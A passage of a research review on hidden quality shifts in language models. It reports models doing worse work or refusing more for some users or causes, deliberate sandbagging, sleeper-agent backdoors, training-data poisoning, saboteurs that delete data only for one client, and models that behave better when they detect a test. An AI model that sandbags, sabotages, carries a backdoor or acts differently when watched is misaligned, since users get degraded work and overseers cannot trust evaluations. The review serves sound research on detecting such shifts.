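The largest shifts in this literature appear on exam questions. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2026) put a short biography of the user before each question. The study used 1,000 science questions from SciQ and 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. All were multiple choice, so scoring them required no judgment about quality. The study ran each experiment four times on GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Meta's Llama 3 8B.

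In one experiment, they wrote biographies of Americans and Iranians with more or less education, keeping the wording similar and the hobbies identical within each pair. The table gives the percentage of science questions each model answered correctly:

| User | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No biography | 96.2 | 95.6 | 88.7 |
| American, more educated | 95.4 | 94.1 | 67.4 |
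| Iranian, more educated | 96.0 | 94.8 | 77.0 |
| American, less educated | 96.2 | 91.7 | 74.3 |
| Iranian, less educated | 95.4 | 69.3 | 66.0 |

Claude scored 26 points lower with the biography of a less educated Iranian than with no biography. Neither trait alone had nearly as large an effect. On TruthfulQA, the same biography lowered Claude's score from 78.2% to 66.2%. GPT-4's score did not change significantly on either set.

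Llama's results are harder to read as bias against disadvantaged users. Its science score fell by 21 points for the more educated American, and its TruthfulQA score rose slightly with all four biographies. In another experiment, which used anonymised biographies of real doctoral students, Llama scored between 89% and 91% on the science questions for Americans, Iranians and Chinese. The wording of a biography seems to have affected Llama's scores more than the user's education or nationality did.

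Some of Claude's lost marks came from refusals, which counted against accuracy. Claude refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% with no biography. In some cases it said it could not answer confidently given the user's background, although it answered the same question correctly for others. The refused topics included nuclear power, anatomy and the 9/11 attacks. When the researchers examined Claude's refusals, they judged 44% of its responses to less educated users to be condescending or mocking, compared with under 1% for highly educated users. The 10.9% is an average over several biographies and both sets of questions, so it does not show how much of the 26-point drop came from refusals rather than wrong answers.

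Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest two causes. Models may learn prejudice against non-native speakers from their training text. Training on human ratings of their answers may also teach models to give less accurate answers to people who seem less educated, because raters who know little about a subject may prefer answers that confirm their mistaken beliefs.

*Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues, 2026) is a smaller audit of how models address users. It gave 30 requests for career advice to GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B, varying the user's age and gender and whether they were born in the United States. Neither model refused any request. GPT-4 used more hedging words such as "might" for younger men than for older American-born women, and Llama was less positive towards older immigrant women than towards younger immigrant men.

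These are differences in tone, and the audit did not measure whether the advice was worse. The hedging gap was less than one extra word per reply. Each comparison used 30 pairs of replies, with one reply per prompt. The researchers compared all 28 possible pairs of the eight identities on four measures, which makes 112 comparisons per model. Five or six of these would be significant by chance at the 5% level. Amiri-Margavi and colleagues did not correct for this and call their results exploratory.

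### Evidence from newer models

The models in the vulnerable-users study date from early 2024, so its figures may not apply to current ones. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested seven newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. The models wrote essays, grant abstracts and technical incident reports, and translated Chinese text into English. The prompt described the task as a competition and, in most versions, named a cause that a sponsor would fund if the model's work won. Three language models then judged pairs of outputs without seeing the cause.

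Work for a harmful cause won only 40.5% of comparisons with work for which the prompt named no cause. If the cause made no difference, the win rate would be about 50%. The rate was 29.9% for grant abstracts, but for incident reports the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The researchers had removed refusals, so the models did the task but apparently did it less well, as a sandbagging model would.

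This is probably the best evidence of a silent drop in quality in recent models, though a model asked to help fund something harmful could reasonably treat the cause as relevant. The comparison prompt also mentioned no sponsor, so the extra text may explain some of the effect.

Zhou and Ackerman also found a limit to such effects. They inferred each model's preferences by asking it to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving the lives of people of different nationalities. They then had the models do work on behalf of those outcomes. Work for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of comparisons with work for a less preferred one, which is no better than chance. Work done under a direct instruction to try hard won 76.8% of comparisons, so the models could write better and the judges could detect the difference. A model may therefore favour one nationality when asked to choose without doing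 worse work on behalf of another.

*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau et al., 2026) tested how often 24 American and Chinese models refused to help a user gain power or take it from someone else, swapping the nationalities of the user and the target. Models were somewhat more willing to help reduce the power of a target from the United States or its allies than one from China or its allies, but the raw refusal rates differed by at most 1.7 percentage points. The study found no bias beyond chance when it swapped two neutral countries, or in requests that did not involve power.

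American and Chinese models leaned the same way. This is some evidence against the idea that a model's political biases follow its developer's country, which CrowdStrike's explanation might suggest. But Martorell and colleagues did not measure how good the models' help was. They also found that models were more likely to refuse when the user claimed to be an AI agent, and that for requests involving power, this claim roughly doubled the odds of refusal.

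In medicine, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) put demographic descriptions before clinical questions and left the clinical facts unchanged. The answer changed in 1,097 of 5,400 comparisons, or 20.3%. For OpenBioLLM, a medical model, several descriptions changed more than 60% of answers. Some models tended to move towards more aggressive care, while most of DeepSeek's changes were neither more nor less aggressive. A different answer is not always worse, and some answers would have changed even without the descriptions. Cho and colleagues found mismatched outputs in 10% of tests even when they used the same input twice.

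Not every recent study found a shift. In *Gendered Prompting and LLM Code Review*, Janzen, Eroglu and colleagues (2026) asked 59 people to solve the same programming tasks with a language model of their choice. Women and men wrote requests in their own words, and the resulting code passed tests at similar rates and was of similar quality. With only 97 submissions, the study could easily have missed a difference of a few points.

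### What might cause a shift

Researchers have suggested several ways in which a model could develop a shift that nobody planted. One is learned association, in which a word lowers quality because of what accompanied it in training. Another is inference about the user, in which the model guesses what the person knows or wants and changes its answer to suit. A third is distraction, in which extra text of any kind interferes with the task. The explanations predict different results in tests that researchers could run:

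| Cause | Placebo modifier of the same length | Identity shown only by writing style | Same description, but of someone other than the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned association | No shift | Little or no shift | Shift |
| Inference about the user | No shift | Shift | No shift |
| Distraction | Shift | No shift if the length is the same | Shift |

Learned association fits CrowdStrike's results best, since the prompts described a client and R1 reacted strongly to one group's name. It could also explain why models wrote worse for harmful causes. Even a harmless phrase may have associations that make responses worse. *Saying "for AI safety research" made models refuse more* describes a small test in which models had to rewrite 100 harmful requests as safe ones. Adding "for AI safety research" made Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro refuse more often, while Gemini 2.5 Flash gave partial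 or poorer answers instead.

Positive associations can also lower accuracy. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models were less accurate on texts about people, countries and companies they were biased towards or against. Among politicians, models scored low on texts about both Jacinda Ardern and Nicolás Maduro. In these tests the name was part of the text the model had to analyse, so a strong bias in either direction could interfere with the analysis.

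Inference about the user plausibly explains why Claude is reluctant to answer less educated people and why Gemini writes longer code for junior developers, but it may not be the full explanation. If it were, implying an identity should have much the same effect as stating it. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) tested this with Google's Gemma-3-12B and Alibaba's Qwen-3-VL-8B. The models refused more often when users said they were Black, but almost never refused when the instruction was in African American English with no mention of race. This suggests that the models were reacting to the explicit label, although the dialect version also changed the wording and tone of the instruction, which may have affected refusals in other ways.

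Distraction could explain why all 18 personas moved each coding model in the same direction. It also fits the drop in Llama's science score for every user with a generated biography. Gupta and colleagues cite earlier work in which irrelevant details about a persona reduced performance by up to 30%. But distraction cannot easily explain Claude's results for the two Iranians. Their biographies were nearly the same apart from education, yet Claude answered 94.8% of the science questions correctly for one and 69.3% for the other.

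## The view that most reported shifts are artefacts of measurement

Sceptics doubt that many of the reported shifts exist. Their main example is the CrowdStrike result, which two groups have failed to reproduce.

### The failed repeats

Gerson Kroiz and Aditya Singh made the better documented attempt in MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. CrowdStrike had not published its tasks or its judge's instructions, so they had to write their own. They compared two of the politically sensitive modifiers with a control.

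Their closest copy of the original test used 20 tasks, with five programs for each task and modifier. An LLM judge scored every program from 1 to 5. They saw no noticeable difference between the sensitive modifiers and the control. They also saw no difference when they replaced the scale with a yes/no question suited to each task, such as whether the code was vulnerable to SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into a form.

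In another test, Kroiz and Singh ran the same modifiers across 282 samples using CyberSecEval 4, a set of security tests that Meta and CrowdStrike built. A program, rather than an LLM judge, scanned the code for known kinds of flaw. They saw no difference there either.

They also checked whether DeepSeek-R1 became worse at programming in general. They used problems from LiveCodeBench, a standard coding benchmark, and wrote others in the style of SWE-bench, in which a model must fix faults in an existing software project. One prompt told R1 that it worked for a Falun Gong company that supplied control software to water treatment plants, promoted Falun Gong ideology and wanted to take over every Chinese company in its industry. R1 still solved the problems normally. On the SWE-bench-style problems, it began to refuse only when the prompt also linked the company to "a Falun Gong terrorist group".

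Kroiz and Singh warn that the failure may be their own. CrowdStrike left out many details of its design, and neither Kroiz nor Singh has a background in security, which they think may matter when writing instructions for a judge.

In 2026 a second group, working independently of Kroiz and Singh, reported that it had also failed to reproduce the result. It gave no details of its tasks, modifiers or grader, so its report adds little to the evidence against the result. CrowdStrike does not appear to have answered either group.

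### One scenario out of 121

Other sceptics object to CrowdStrike's choice of what to publish. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, calls the result "genuinely concerning" but suspects CrowdStrike of cherry-picking the example of a control system in Tibet. Uren assumes that the unpublished rates for Taiwan, Hong Kong and Tibet in general were less striking.

An earlier account of the same research supports this guess. Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors* quotes the Washington Post's report that control systems were the riskiest type of request even when the prompt named no group. According to the Post, such requests on behalf of Tibet, Taiwan or Falun Gong were only "somewhat more apt" to produce poor code. CrowdStrike's example therefore combined a sensitive place with the type of client that already had the worst results.

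If each rate comes from 250 programs, 57 were flawed for control systems in general (22.8%) and 68 for those in Tibet (27.2%). A test that ignores the pairing by task gives a $t$ of about 1.1, well below the 1.97 needed for significance. The difference in the only published comparison that isolates Tibet could therefore easily be due to chance, although a paired analysis of the full data might be more sensitive.

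The list of modifiers suggests that CrowdStrike has much better evidence than it published. Of the 25 options for the client, 13 are named organisations and 12 are more general. If CrowdStrike combined only the general ones with the nine options for the place or group, it would have tested 12 × 9 = 108 combinations. Adding one for each of the 13 named organisations gives 121, the number it reports.

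In that case, "based in Tibet" appeared with 12 different clients, which would give about 3,000 programs. The average over all of them would have a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for a single scenario. A four-point gap between this average and the matching average for prompts that name no place would be very hard to attribute to chance. CrowdStrike could calculate both averages from data it already has.

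### How choosing the largest result inflates it

Publishing only the most striking result would be misleading even if CrowdStrike had measured every rate correctly. Suppose no modifier has any effect and R1 has a 19% chance of writing vulnerable code on every task. A tester tries 120 modifiers and collects 250 programs for each. Most of the measured rates will fall between 14% and 24%, but the highest of the 120 will typically be about 25.5%. A tester who published only that rate would report a false rise of 6.5 points, or about a third.

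A real effect can also look much bigger than it is. If every modifier raised the true rate to 22%, the highest measured rate would typically be about 29%, so the published rise would be ten points when the true rise was three. The highest measured rate is usually inflated by chance, so it will tend to fall when someone tests that modifier again. If the true effect is small, a failure to replicate a result selected for being the highest is therefore expected.

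This does not prove that the Tibet figure is a fluke. In the imaginary test with no effects, at least one of the 120 rates would reach 27.2% only about 11% of the time. It is also not clear that CrowdStrike chose its highest rate. The rate reported for the Islamic State was higher, at 42.1%, and chance could not explain it even if R1's refusals left fewer than 100 programs.

CrowdStrike also says that several modifiers made a statistically significant difference, but it does not name its test or say whether it corrected for multiple comparisons. Among 120 modifiers with no effect, about six would appear significant at the 5% level, half of them because the code looked safer. CrowdStrike's best defence is that the harmful modifiers it names (Falun Gong, Uyghurs and Tibet) all concern topics that are sensitive in China. False positives would be no more likely for sensitive phrases than for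 others, but CrowdStrike has not shown that the others produced fewer significant results.

### When the scoring method creates the shift

A shift can also come from how a tester scores the answers. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) examines this problem in prompt sensitivity, the tendency of a model's score to change when someone rewords the instructions. Earlier researchers had found large effects of this kind and treated them as a weakness of the models, but Hua and colleagues suspected that the effects came from the scoring.

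The study tested seven models, including Google's Gemma-2 and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, on six sets of questions. Each set had 12 templates that asked for the same thing in different ways, for example by labelling the options with numbers or letters. Each model always chose the most likely next token, so random sampling should not have added differences. The study scored the answers both with the simple rules common in earlier work and with an LLM judge that could see the correct answer.

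The simple rules could easily miss a right answer. For multiple-choice questions, they compared the probabilities the model gave to the options and ignored its written reply. One template asked the model to reply "I have chosen option" followed by its choice, and those probabilities may poorly predict what it would write. For questions about stories, the rules counted matching words, so "Fifty years" earned only half marks when the expected answer was "50 years".

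On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the 12 templates under the simple rules. The standard deviation was 28 percentage points under those rules and 0.5 points with the LLM judge. The scoring method also affected which models appeared best. The table shows how well the rankings from different templates agreed, where 1 means every template ranked the models in the same order and 0 means the rankings were unrelated.

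| Question set | Simple rules | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA (science) | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The simple rules did as well as the LLM judge in mathematics because they used algebra software to recognise when two expressions were equal. So simple rules can work well if they accept every correct way of writing an answer. Changing the judge from a Google model to an OpenAI one made little difference on ARC-Challenge. Two older models also had much steadier scores with an LLM judge, so improvements in newer models don't fully explain the stability.

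To check the judge, three students marked one model's answers to a sample of 50 questions from each set, under all 12 templates. They mostly agreed with the judge. But only 73% of the questions, and 52% of those from GPQA Diamond, had the same mark under every template. This limits the argument, because on the other questions changing the template could make a right answer wrong or a wrong one right.

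Hua and colleagues take these results as evidence that templates have minimal impact on correctness. This fairly describes the average scores but not the results on individual questions. Gains on some questions can cancel out losses on others, as they did when Zhang and colleagues put irrelevant text in front of exam questions.

The study is also only indirect evidence about quality shifts. It varied the form of the instructions, not the identity or politics of the user. Its replies were also easy to grade, because the judge could compare each one with a known answer. A judge deciding whether a payment handler is secure has no such answer, so replacing simple rules with an LLM judge could add errors rather than remove them.

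Similar scoring problems affect some of the reported shifts, including GPT-OSS's gain from personas and Claude's 26-point drop when the biography described a less educated Iranian user. A sceptic could argue that Claude refused rather than answered badly, but the biography still made a difference.

### How much the failed repeats prove

The failed repeats are weak evidence that R1 has no such shift, because either test could easily have missed an effect of the size CrowdStrike reported. In the closest copy of CrowdStrike's test, Kroiz and Singh had only 100 programs per modifier. If the true rates were 19% without Tibet and 27.2% with it, a test of that size would find a significant difference only a little more than one time in four, ignoring the pairing. The CyberSecEval test may have been better. If it had 282 samples per modifier, it would find a significant difference at those rates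 about two times in three.

The two groups also seem to have measured different things. Kroiz and Singh's first judge counted 85% of the programs with no modifier as vulnerable, compared with 19% in the original test. One commenter doubted the judge's verdicts, but read some of R1's programs and concluded they were insecure. Kroiz and Singh's tasks may therefore have been harder to do securely than CrowdStrike's, or their standard may have been stricter. The commenter also thought the trigger words might make the code slightly worse.

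The difference in refusals is harder to explain. CrowdStrike reported that R1 refused 45% of requests for Falun Gong, yet in Kroiz and Singh's tests R1 kept working for a Falun Gong company until they mentioned terrorism. Recognising a refusal takes no security expertise, so a badly written judge can't be the cause. The cause may be the tasks, the longer description of the company or the way each group ran the model. Until the cause is known, it's hard to know whether the two groups were testing the same behaviour.

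Both sides are harder to refute because CrowdStrike has not disclosed its tasks or judge. Supporters can say that any failed repeat used the wrong tasks, and sceptics can reply that nobody outside the company can check whether the original tasks or judge produced the result. The sceptics have the stronger argument in one respect, because CrowdStrike claims that R1's code will be less secure on average when the trigger words are present, not just on the 50 tasks it tested. If that is true, the effect should appear on other reasonable coding tasks too. Kroiz and Singh's failures to reproduce it are therefore weak evidence against the general claim, even if they are almost no evidence about the original 50 tasks.

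### New positive results on other models

Two more recent findings support the view that the shifts are real. Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code* reports that three of four Chinese models wrote more vulnerable code when the user appeared to work for the US government. One produced 130% more vulnerabilities, while the American model in the test, Claude Opus 4.6, showed no such effect. Arghire's *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code* (2026) reports that code from Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder was 19% more likely to be hackable when the model was told it was working for a US defence contractor.

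These results make it less likely that CrowdStrike's finding was a pure accident, but neither repeats its test, since they concern different models and clients. They also don't fully agree with the original result. According to Tom's Hardware, R1 wrote its most secure code for American customers. A model from another company could have the opposite bias, but then the theory that Chinese models write worse code for China's opponents would be too simple.

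The sceptics' questions about selection and sample size also apply here. The 130% figure comes from one of the four Chinese models. Booz Allen (2026) ran more than 2,800 trials, but divided them among five models, several kinds of user, and tasks that included writing code and finding planted flaws, so there may be few trials behind any one comparison. Relative increases are hard to judge without the starting rate. A 19% increase could mean a rise from 5% to about 6%, or from 50% to about 60%. Booz Allen is a consulting firm that does much of its business with the US government, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

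### What a decisive repeat would need

The easiest step would be for CrowdStrike to publish its 50 tasks, its judge's instructions, and the vulnerability and refusal rates for all 121 versions of the prompt. Anyone could then see whether the sensitive phrases stand out from the harmless ones. Publishing the programs the model wrote would be even better, because others could regrade them without running the model.

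A new test should use the January 2025 release of R1, CrowdStrike's system prompt and the original tasks. It should first try to reproduce two of CrowdStrike's simpler findings, the 19% baseline and the 45% refusal rate for Falun Gong. If either result is very different, the testers need to find out why before drawing any conclusion about Tibet.

The main comparison could use three prompts for the same client: "for an industrial control system", that phrase plus "based in Tibet", and that phrase plus a placebo place. The placebo should have few programmers and no special political importance to China, such as Fiji. If the code is equally bad for Tibet and Fiji, political training is probably not the reason.

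The test would need about 1,500 programs per prompt, or 30 for each of the 50 tasks, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 22.8% to 27.2%, again ignoring the pairing. The three prompts would take 4,500 requests, about a seventh of the number CrowdStrike sent to each model. Finding no difference would also be informative at that size, because the margin of error would be only about three points either way. A second set of tasks, written by someone else, would show whether any effect extends beyond CrowdStrike's 50.

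At least two graders should score the programs, including CrowdStrike's original judge and a method that doesn't rely on a language model, such as attacking each program with known exploits. The testers should hide each program's prompt from the graders, which would require removing any mention of Tibet or Fiji from the code and its comments.

The testers should also fix the tasks, prompts and analysis before they generate any code. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (Andročec, 2026) is a good model. Andročec wrote specifications for 100 web applications and recorded a digital fingerprint of the files so that any later change would show. Two coding tools, Claude Code and Codex, then built each application with and without a paragraph of security requirements in the prompt. The rest of the prompt was identical, character for character. Each tool built the two versions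 one after the other, so a software update rarely came between them. Andročec also kept the data from the 14 applications that did not work properly.

The security paragraph reduced the number of reported security findings by about a third with both tools (95% confidence interval 29% to 40%). This was not a quality shift, because the paragraph was obviously relevant to the task. The interval shows that a controlled test of this size can measure a large effect quite precisely.

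Andročec also had to revise a conclusion from an earlier study of 12 programs, in which the versions with security instructions had no severe flaws. In the 400 applications, the same instructions increased the number of severe findings, even though the total number of findings fell. With the instructions, the tools added about twice as many outside software packages, and the scanners reported known flaws in those packages. Severe findings in the code the tools wrote themselves fell by nearly half. A tester who chose between these counts after seeing the results could report either that the instructions helped or that they did harm. Anyone repeating the CrowdStrike test therefore needs to name the main measure in advance.

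## The view that the most serious shifts are hidden behind rare triggers

A good repeat of the CrowdStrike test could show whether DeepSeek-R1 writes worse code for clients in Tibet, but it could not rule out worse code for some other client, place or date that nobody has thought to try. Some researchers think the most harmful shifts have untested triggers like these. If a common phrase made a model write insecure code, somebody would probably notice, so the shifts that testing misses are likely to have unusual triggers. Anyone who planted a shift would also choose a trigger that testers were unlikely to use.

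Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) make a similar argument in *Unknown Unknowns* about "hidden intentions", their term for patterns in a model's output that steer users without their knowledge. Unsafe code is one of their ten categories. They argue that these patterns may appear only with certain phrasings or types of user, and only some of the time, so an auditor who samples ordinary prompts may never see them.

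Rarity also makes an affected output harder to identify when the auditor does see one. Suppose that one output in a thousand is affected, and that a detector catches 90% of affected outputs but also flags 5% of normal ones. It will flag about 51 outputs in every thousand, of which about one will be affected. Srivastav and colleagues tried several detectors, including LLM judges, on deliberately obvious examples they had made, and found none that would be reliable when real cases are rare.

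### A model that wrote worse code in 2024

The best-known planted shift comes from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the 2024 prompts increased vulnerabilities up to fivefold. Without the trigger, the models behaved much like normal ones.

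That is far larger than the rise CrowdStrike reported for Tibet. A paired test comparing the two years would have found it easily, but a tester in 2023 would have had little reason to compare them. Many applications put the current date in the system prompt, so a model with this backdoor could have passed every test before its release and then started writing insecure code for those applications on 1 January.

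Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the behaviour with standard safety training. They trained the models on examples of good behaviour, rewarded helpful and harmless answers, and used adversarial training, which corrects a model's responses to prompts chosen to provoke bad behaviour. None of these methods reliably worked. In some settings, adversarial training made the models better at recognising the exact trigger, so near-matches became less likely to set off the bad behaviour, which made it harder to find.

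Cadenza Labs later published an open-source version of the sleeper agents, which *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) used to test a detection method. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) made models whose trigger was a type of client rather than a date. They trained three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage only work done for Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code.

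The three saboteurs scored about as well as two benign models on standard capability benchmarks. On most tasks unrelated to Anthropic, subtle flaws were no more common in their work than in the benign models' work. The exception was a set of coding tasks formatted like the training examples, where some sabotage appeared. Treutlein and colleagues concluded that such models would be hard to tell from benign ones without tests on the kind of task they sabotage.

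They then tested whether Anthropic's usual audit could find the saboteurs. An automated agent generated about 2,100 test conversations. A researcher who did not know which models were which reviewed the results and correctly identified all five models within two hours. The agent's own summary and scores exposed only one saboteur. The agent had usually flagged the sabotage in individual conversations, but averaging scores over thousands of conversations hid this evidence.

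The researcher had advantages that an outside tester would lack. The audit already scored models on whether they sabotaged Anthropic, and nobody had trained these models to hide their behavior. An auditor without a particular client in mind would have had a much harder job.

### How training data can plant a shift

Hubinger and colleagues controlled their models' training. An outsider would have to slip harmful documents into the training data, much of which developers collect from the public web. Earlier research assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the data, so attacks would become impractical as datasets grew.

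Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents mattered much more than their percentage of the training data. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the values a model learns in training). Planting 250 documents was enough to create a backdoor at every size, although 100 was not. In the largest models, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

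The backdoor made the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, which any user would notice. Souly and colleagues chose this behaviour because it is easy to measure during training. Teaching a model to write working code with subtle security holes may take many more documents, but their experiments do not test that.

They also trained an existing model to switch from English to German after a trigger. It kept writing English when the prompt contained a phrase similar to the trigger, so a tester whose guess was close but not exact would still have missed the switch. Further training on clean data gradually weakened the switch, which suggests that some backdoors planted early in training could fade before release.

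Findings differ on whether the number or the percentage of poisoned examples matters. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* describes training models to express more love for Catholicism when a prompt mentioned Ronald Reagan. Using 2,000 poisoned examples with 3,000 clean ones worked as well as using twice as many of each, which suggests that the percentage mattered rather than the number. The researchers could not do the reverse and make a model express more love for Reagan when the prompt mentioned Catholicism. Large models do not seem to be safer. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* compared 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that the larger ones learned harmful behaviour from poisoned data more readily.

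In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that diluting poisoned training data with clean data can make the poison more effective. They told a small model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words. A copy of the model trained only on these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, the copy answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none that did not.

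Earlier work had shown that a model can pick up traits from an identical model's output even when the text seems unrelated to them. In the poisoned lists, the name Michael and the task of listing numbers always appear together, so either could account for the German. Clarke and colleagues suggest that the model associates German mainly with the task, so nothing unusual happens when Michael asks for a story. The clean lists show the same task without the trait, so the name becomes the better explanation.

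They found the same pattern in other experiments, including one with a simple image classifier. The table shows how often each model displayed the behaviour when the trigger was present:

| Poisoned data | Behaviour | Poisoned data alone | Mixed with clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number lists | Answers in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Outdated bird names | Writes as if in the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
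| Examples of cheating a grading rule | Gives misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Mislabelled images of digits | Mistakes other digits for a 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The cheating examples are the most relevant to ordinary development because they came with an instruction that explicitly told the model to cheat. Developers can use such instructions as a safety measure, hoping the model will cheat only when told to. After training on the mixture, the model gave more misaligned answers when the instruction was present. Under a normal prompt, it gave about as many as a model without this training, so a test that used only normal prompts would have missed the increase.

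A developer who checks a dataset by training a model on it alone could therefore approve data that creates a backdoor when combined with other data. But the language models in these experiments had only 4 or 8 billion parameters, and none of the experiments measured the quality of code. The effect also varied, and with enough poisoned examples one model, Google's Gemma-3-4b-it, learned to answer in German without any clean data.

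The findings suggest a possible reason why political training, CrowdStrike's explanation for its results, would harm R1's code only when the prompt contained sensitive words. If bad behaviour in training appeared alongside those words, ordinary examples without them could have taught the model to associate the behaviour with the words. Testing this would require similar experiments with political training data.

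### When the trigger is the test itself

Prompts in a test often look different from real requests. The task may be unusually tidy, the company may be obviously invented, or a tool may return implausible data. These signs should not affect how well a model works. If they do, the model has a quality shift triggered by signs of testing. It might do better because it expects someone to grade the output, or worse because it expects a high score to have bad consequences.

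This is a problem for any paired test in a laboratory, because both prompts may look like tests. Write $q(m, \text{test})$ for the expected score with modifier $m$ when the prompt looks like a test, and $q(m, \text{use})$ for the score when it looks like real use. The tester measures the first of these differences, but users experience the second:

$$\Delta_{\text{test}}(m) = q(m, \text{test}) - q(0, \text{test})$$

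$$\Delta_{\text{use}}(m) = q(m, \text{use}) - q(0, \text{use})$$

Suppose a model in real use writes secure code 80% of the time with the neutral prompt and 60% of the time with the modifier. If it recognises tests and writes secure code 80% of the time with both prompts when tested, the tester will measure no shift, although the true shift is 20 percentage points. More samples would only make the tester more confident in the wrong answer.

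The opposite mistake is also possible, because a modifier can make a prompt look more like a test. A request for payment software from a Falun Gong organisation is unusual, so a model might classify it as a test more often than it would the neutral prompt. The tester could then attribute a difference to the group's name when it was caused by that classification. An equally unusual placebo modifier would help to separate the two effects.

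OpenAI has found that newer models can often tell when they are being tested and may give the answers evaluators expect, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes rates of this awareness as "significant, and not always verbalized", so reading a model's reasoning will not always reveal it. Anthropic also found that the model's awareness of being graded increased during training and was lower in deployment settings.

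Recognising a test matters only if it affects behaviour. Anthropic looked for internal signs of awareness in an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, and found that in about 29% of audit conversations the model privately considered the possibility of a test, according to hugobowne's summary in *Section 4a*. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signals linked to this awareness, the model cooperated more with misuse, hugobowne reports in *Evaluation Awareness*. The change had little effect on deception or power-seeking.

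Some of the model's good behaviour in audits therefore seems to have depended on recognising that it was being audited, although suppressing these signals may have affected other things too. The finding is also limited to what the model was willing to do. There is less evidence about how well models do ordinary work, and it comes from older models.

Chaudhary (2026), in *Finding Ceiling of Evaluation-Awareness*, gave three models a file describing the test along with the questions. One version of the file threatened to remove abilities from models with low scores. Another made the same threat against models that scored above 50%. A separate language model then rewrote the second version repeatedly to find wording that lowered scores as much as possible. The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

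| Model | Task | Low scores punished | High scores punished, simple wording | High scores punished, optimised wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Arithmetic | 99.8 | 99.7 | 26.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Code | 87.2 | 86.6 | 86.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | Arithmetic | 97.8 | 97.8 | 4.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | Code | 82.9 | 87.8 | 54.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Arithmetic | 98.2 | 93.8 | 8.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Code | 86.6 | 86.0 | 0.0 |

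A tester who tried only the simple wording would have concluded that the threat had almost no effect. This supports the worry that a hand-written modifier can miss a large effect. But real tests rarely include a threat to punish good work, and the models may have treated the threat as an instruction to answer badly.

Chaudhary argues against that explanation, reporting that the models gave the right answer in 99.3% of the cases examined when their reasoning was replaced with their reasoning from the first version of the test. But the replacement reasoning had already led to the right answer once, so it would probably have done so again whatever caused the original mistake. In nearly all of these cases, the original reasoning showed signs that the model was underperforming deliberately, so anyone who read it could have caught the problem. That may not be true of newer models that recognise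 tests without mentioning it.

### When the provider weakens the answer

A provider can also make a model perform worse on purpose. The clearest documented case is the hidden safeguard against advanced AI development that Claude Fable 5 had at its release. Anthropic has since rewritten the system card's description of this safeguard, but Willison (2026) quotes the original. The company planned to limit the model's effectiveness by altering the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity or making small changes to its parameters. The original text rules out a switch to a less capable model, which is how Quiroz-Gutierrez describes the hidden safeguard.

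Outsiders would have struggled to find this safeguard by testing ordinary requests. Anthropic estimated that it would affect 0.03% of all traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. At that rate, if CrowdStrike had sent its 30,250 requests to Fable 5, about nine would have received weakened answers, with nothing to mark them. A tester who suspected that AI development was affected could have found the safeguard much more easily.

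The current safeguards are easier to see. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the app passes flagged requests about biology or advanced AI development to Claude Opus 5, and those about offensive hacking to Opus 4.8. The user sees a notice, and a label shows which model answered. Developers using the API must set up this fallback themselves. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes a similar switch to Opus 4.8 for hacking requests sent to Opus 5 and 5.5.

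These switches can cause a context-dependent quality shift even though the original safeguard did not. Anthropic's filters check everything the model reads, including files, search results and its memory of earlier conversations, so an unrelated file about viruses could cause a request for a payment handler to go to a weaker model. The app keeps using the weaker model for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back, so later tasks may suffer too. Anyone running a paired test on these models needs to record which model produced each answer.

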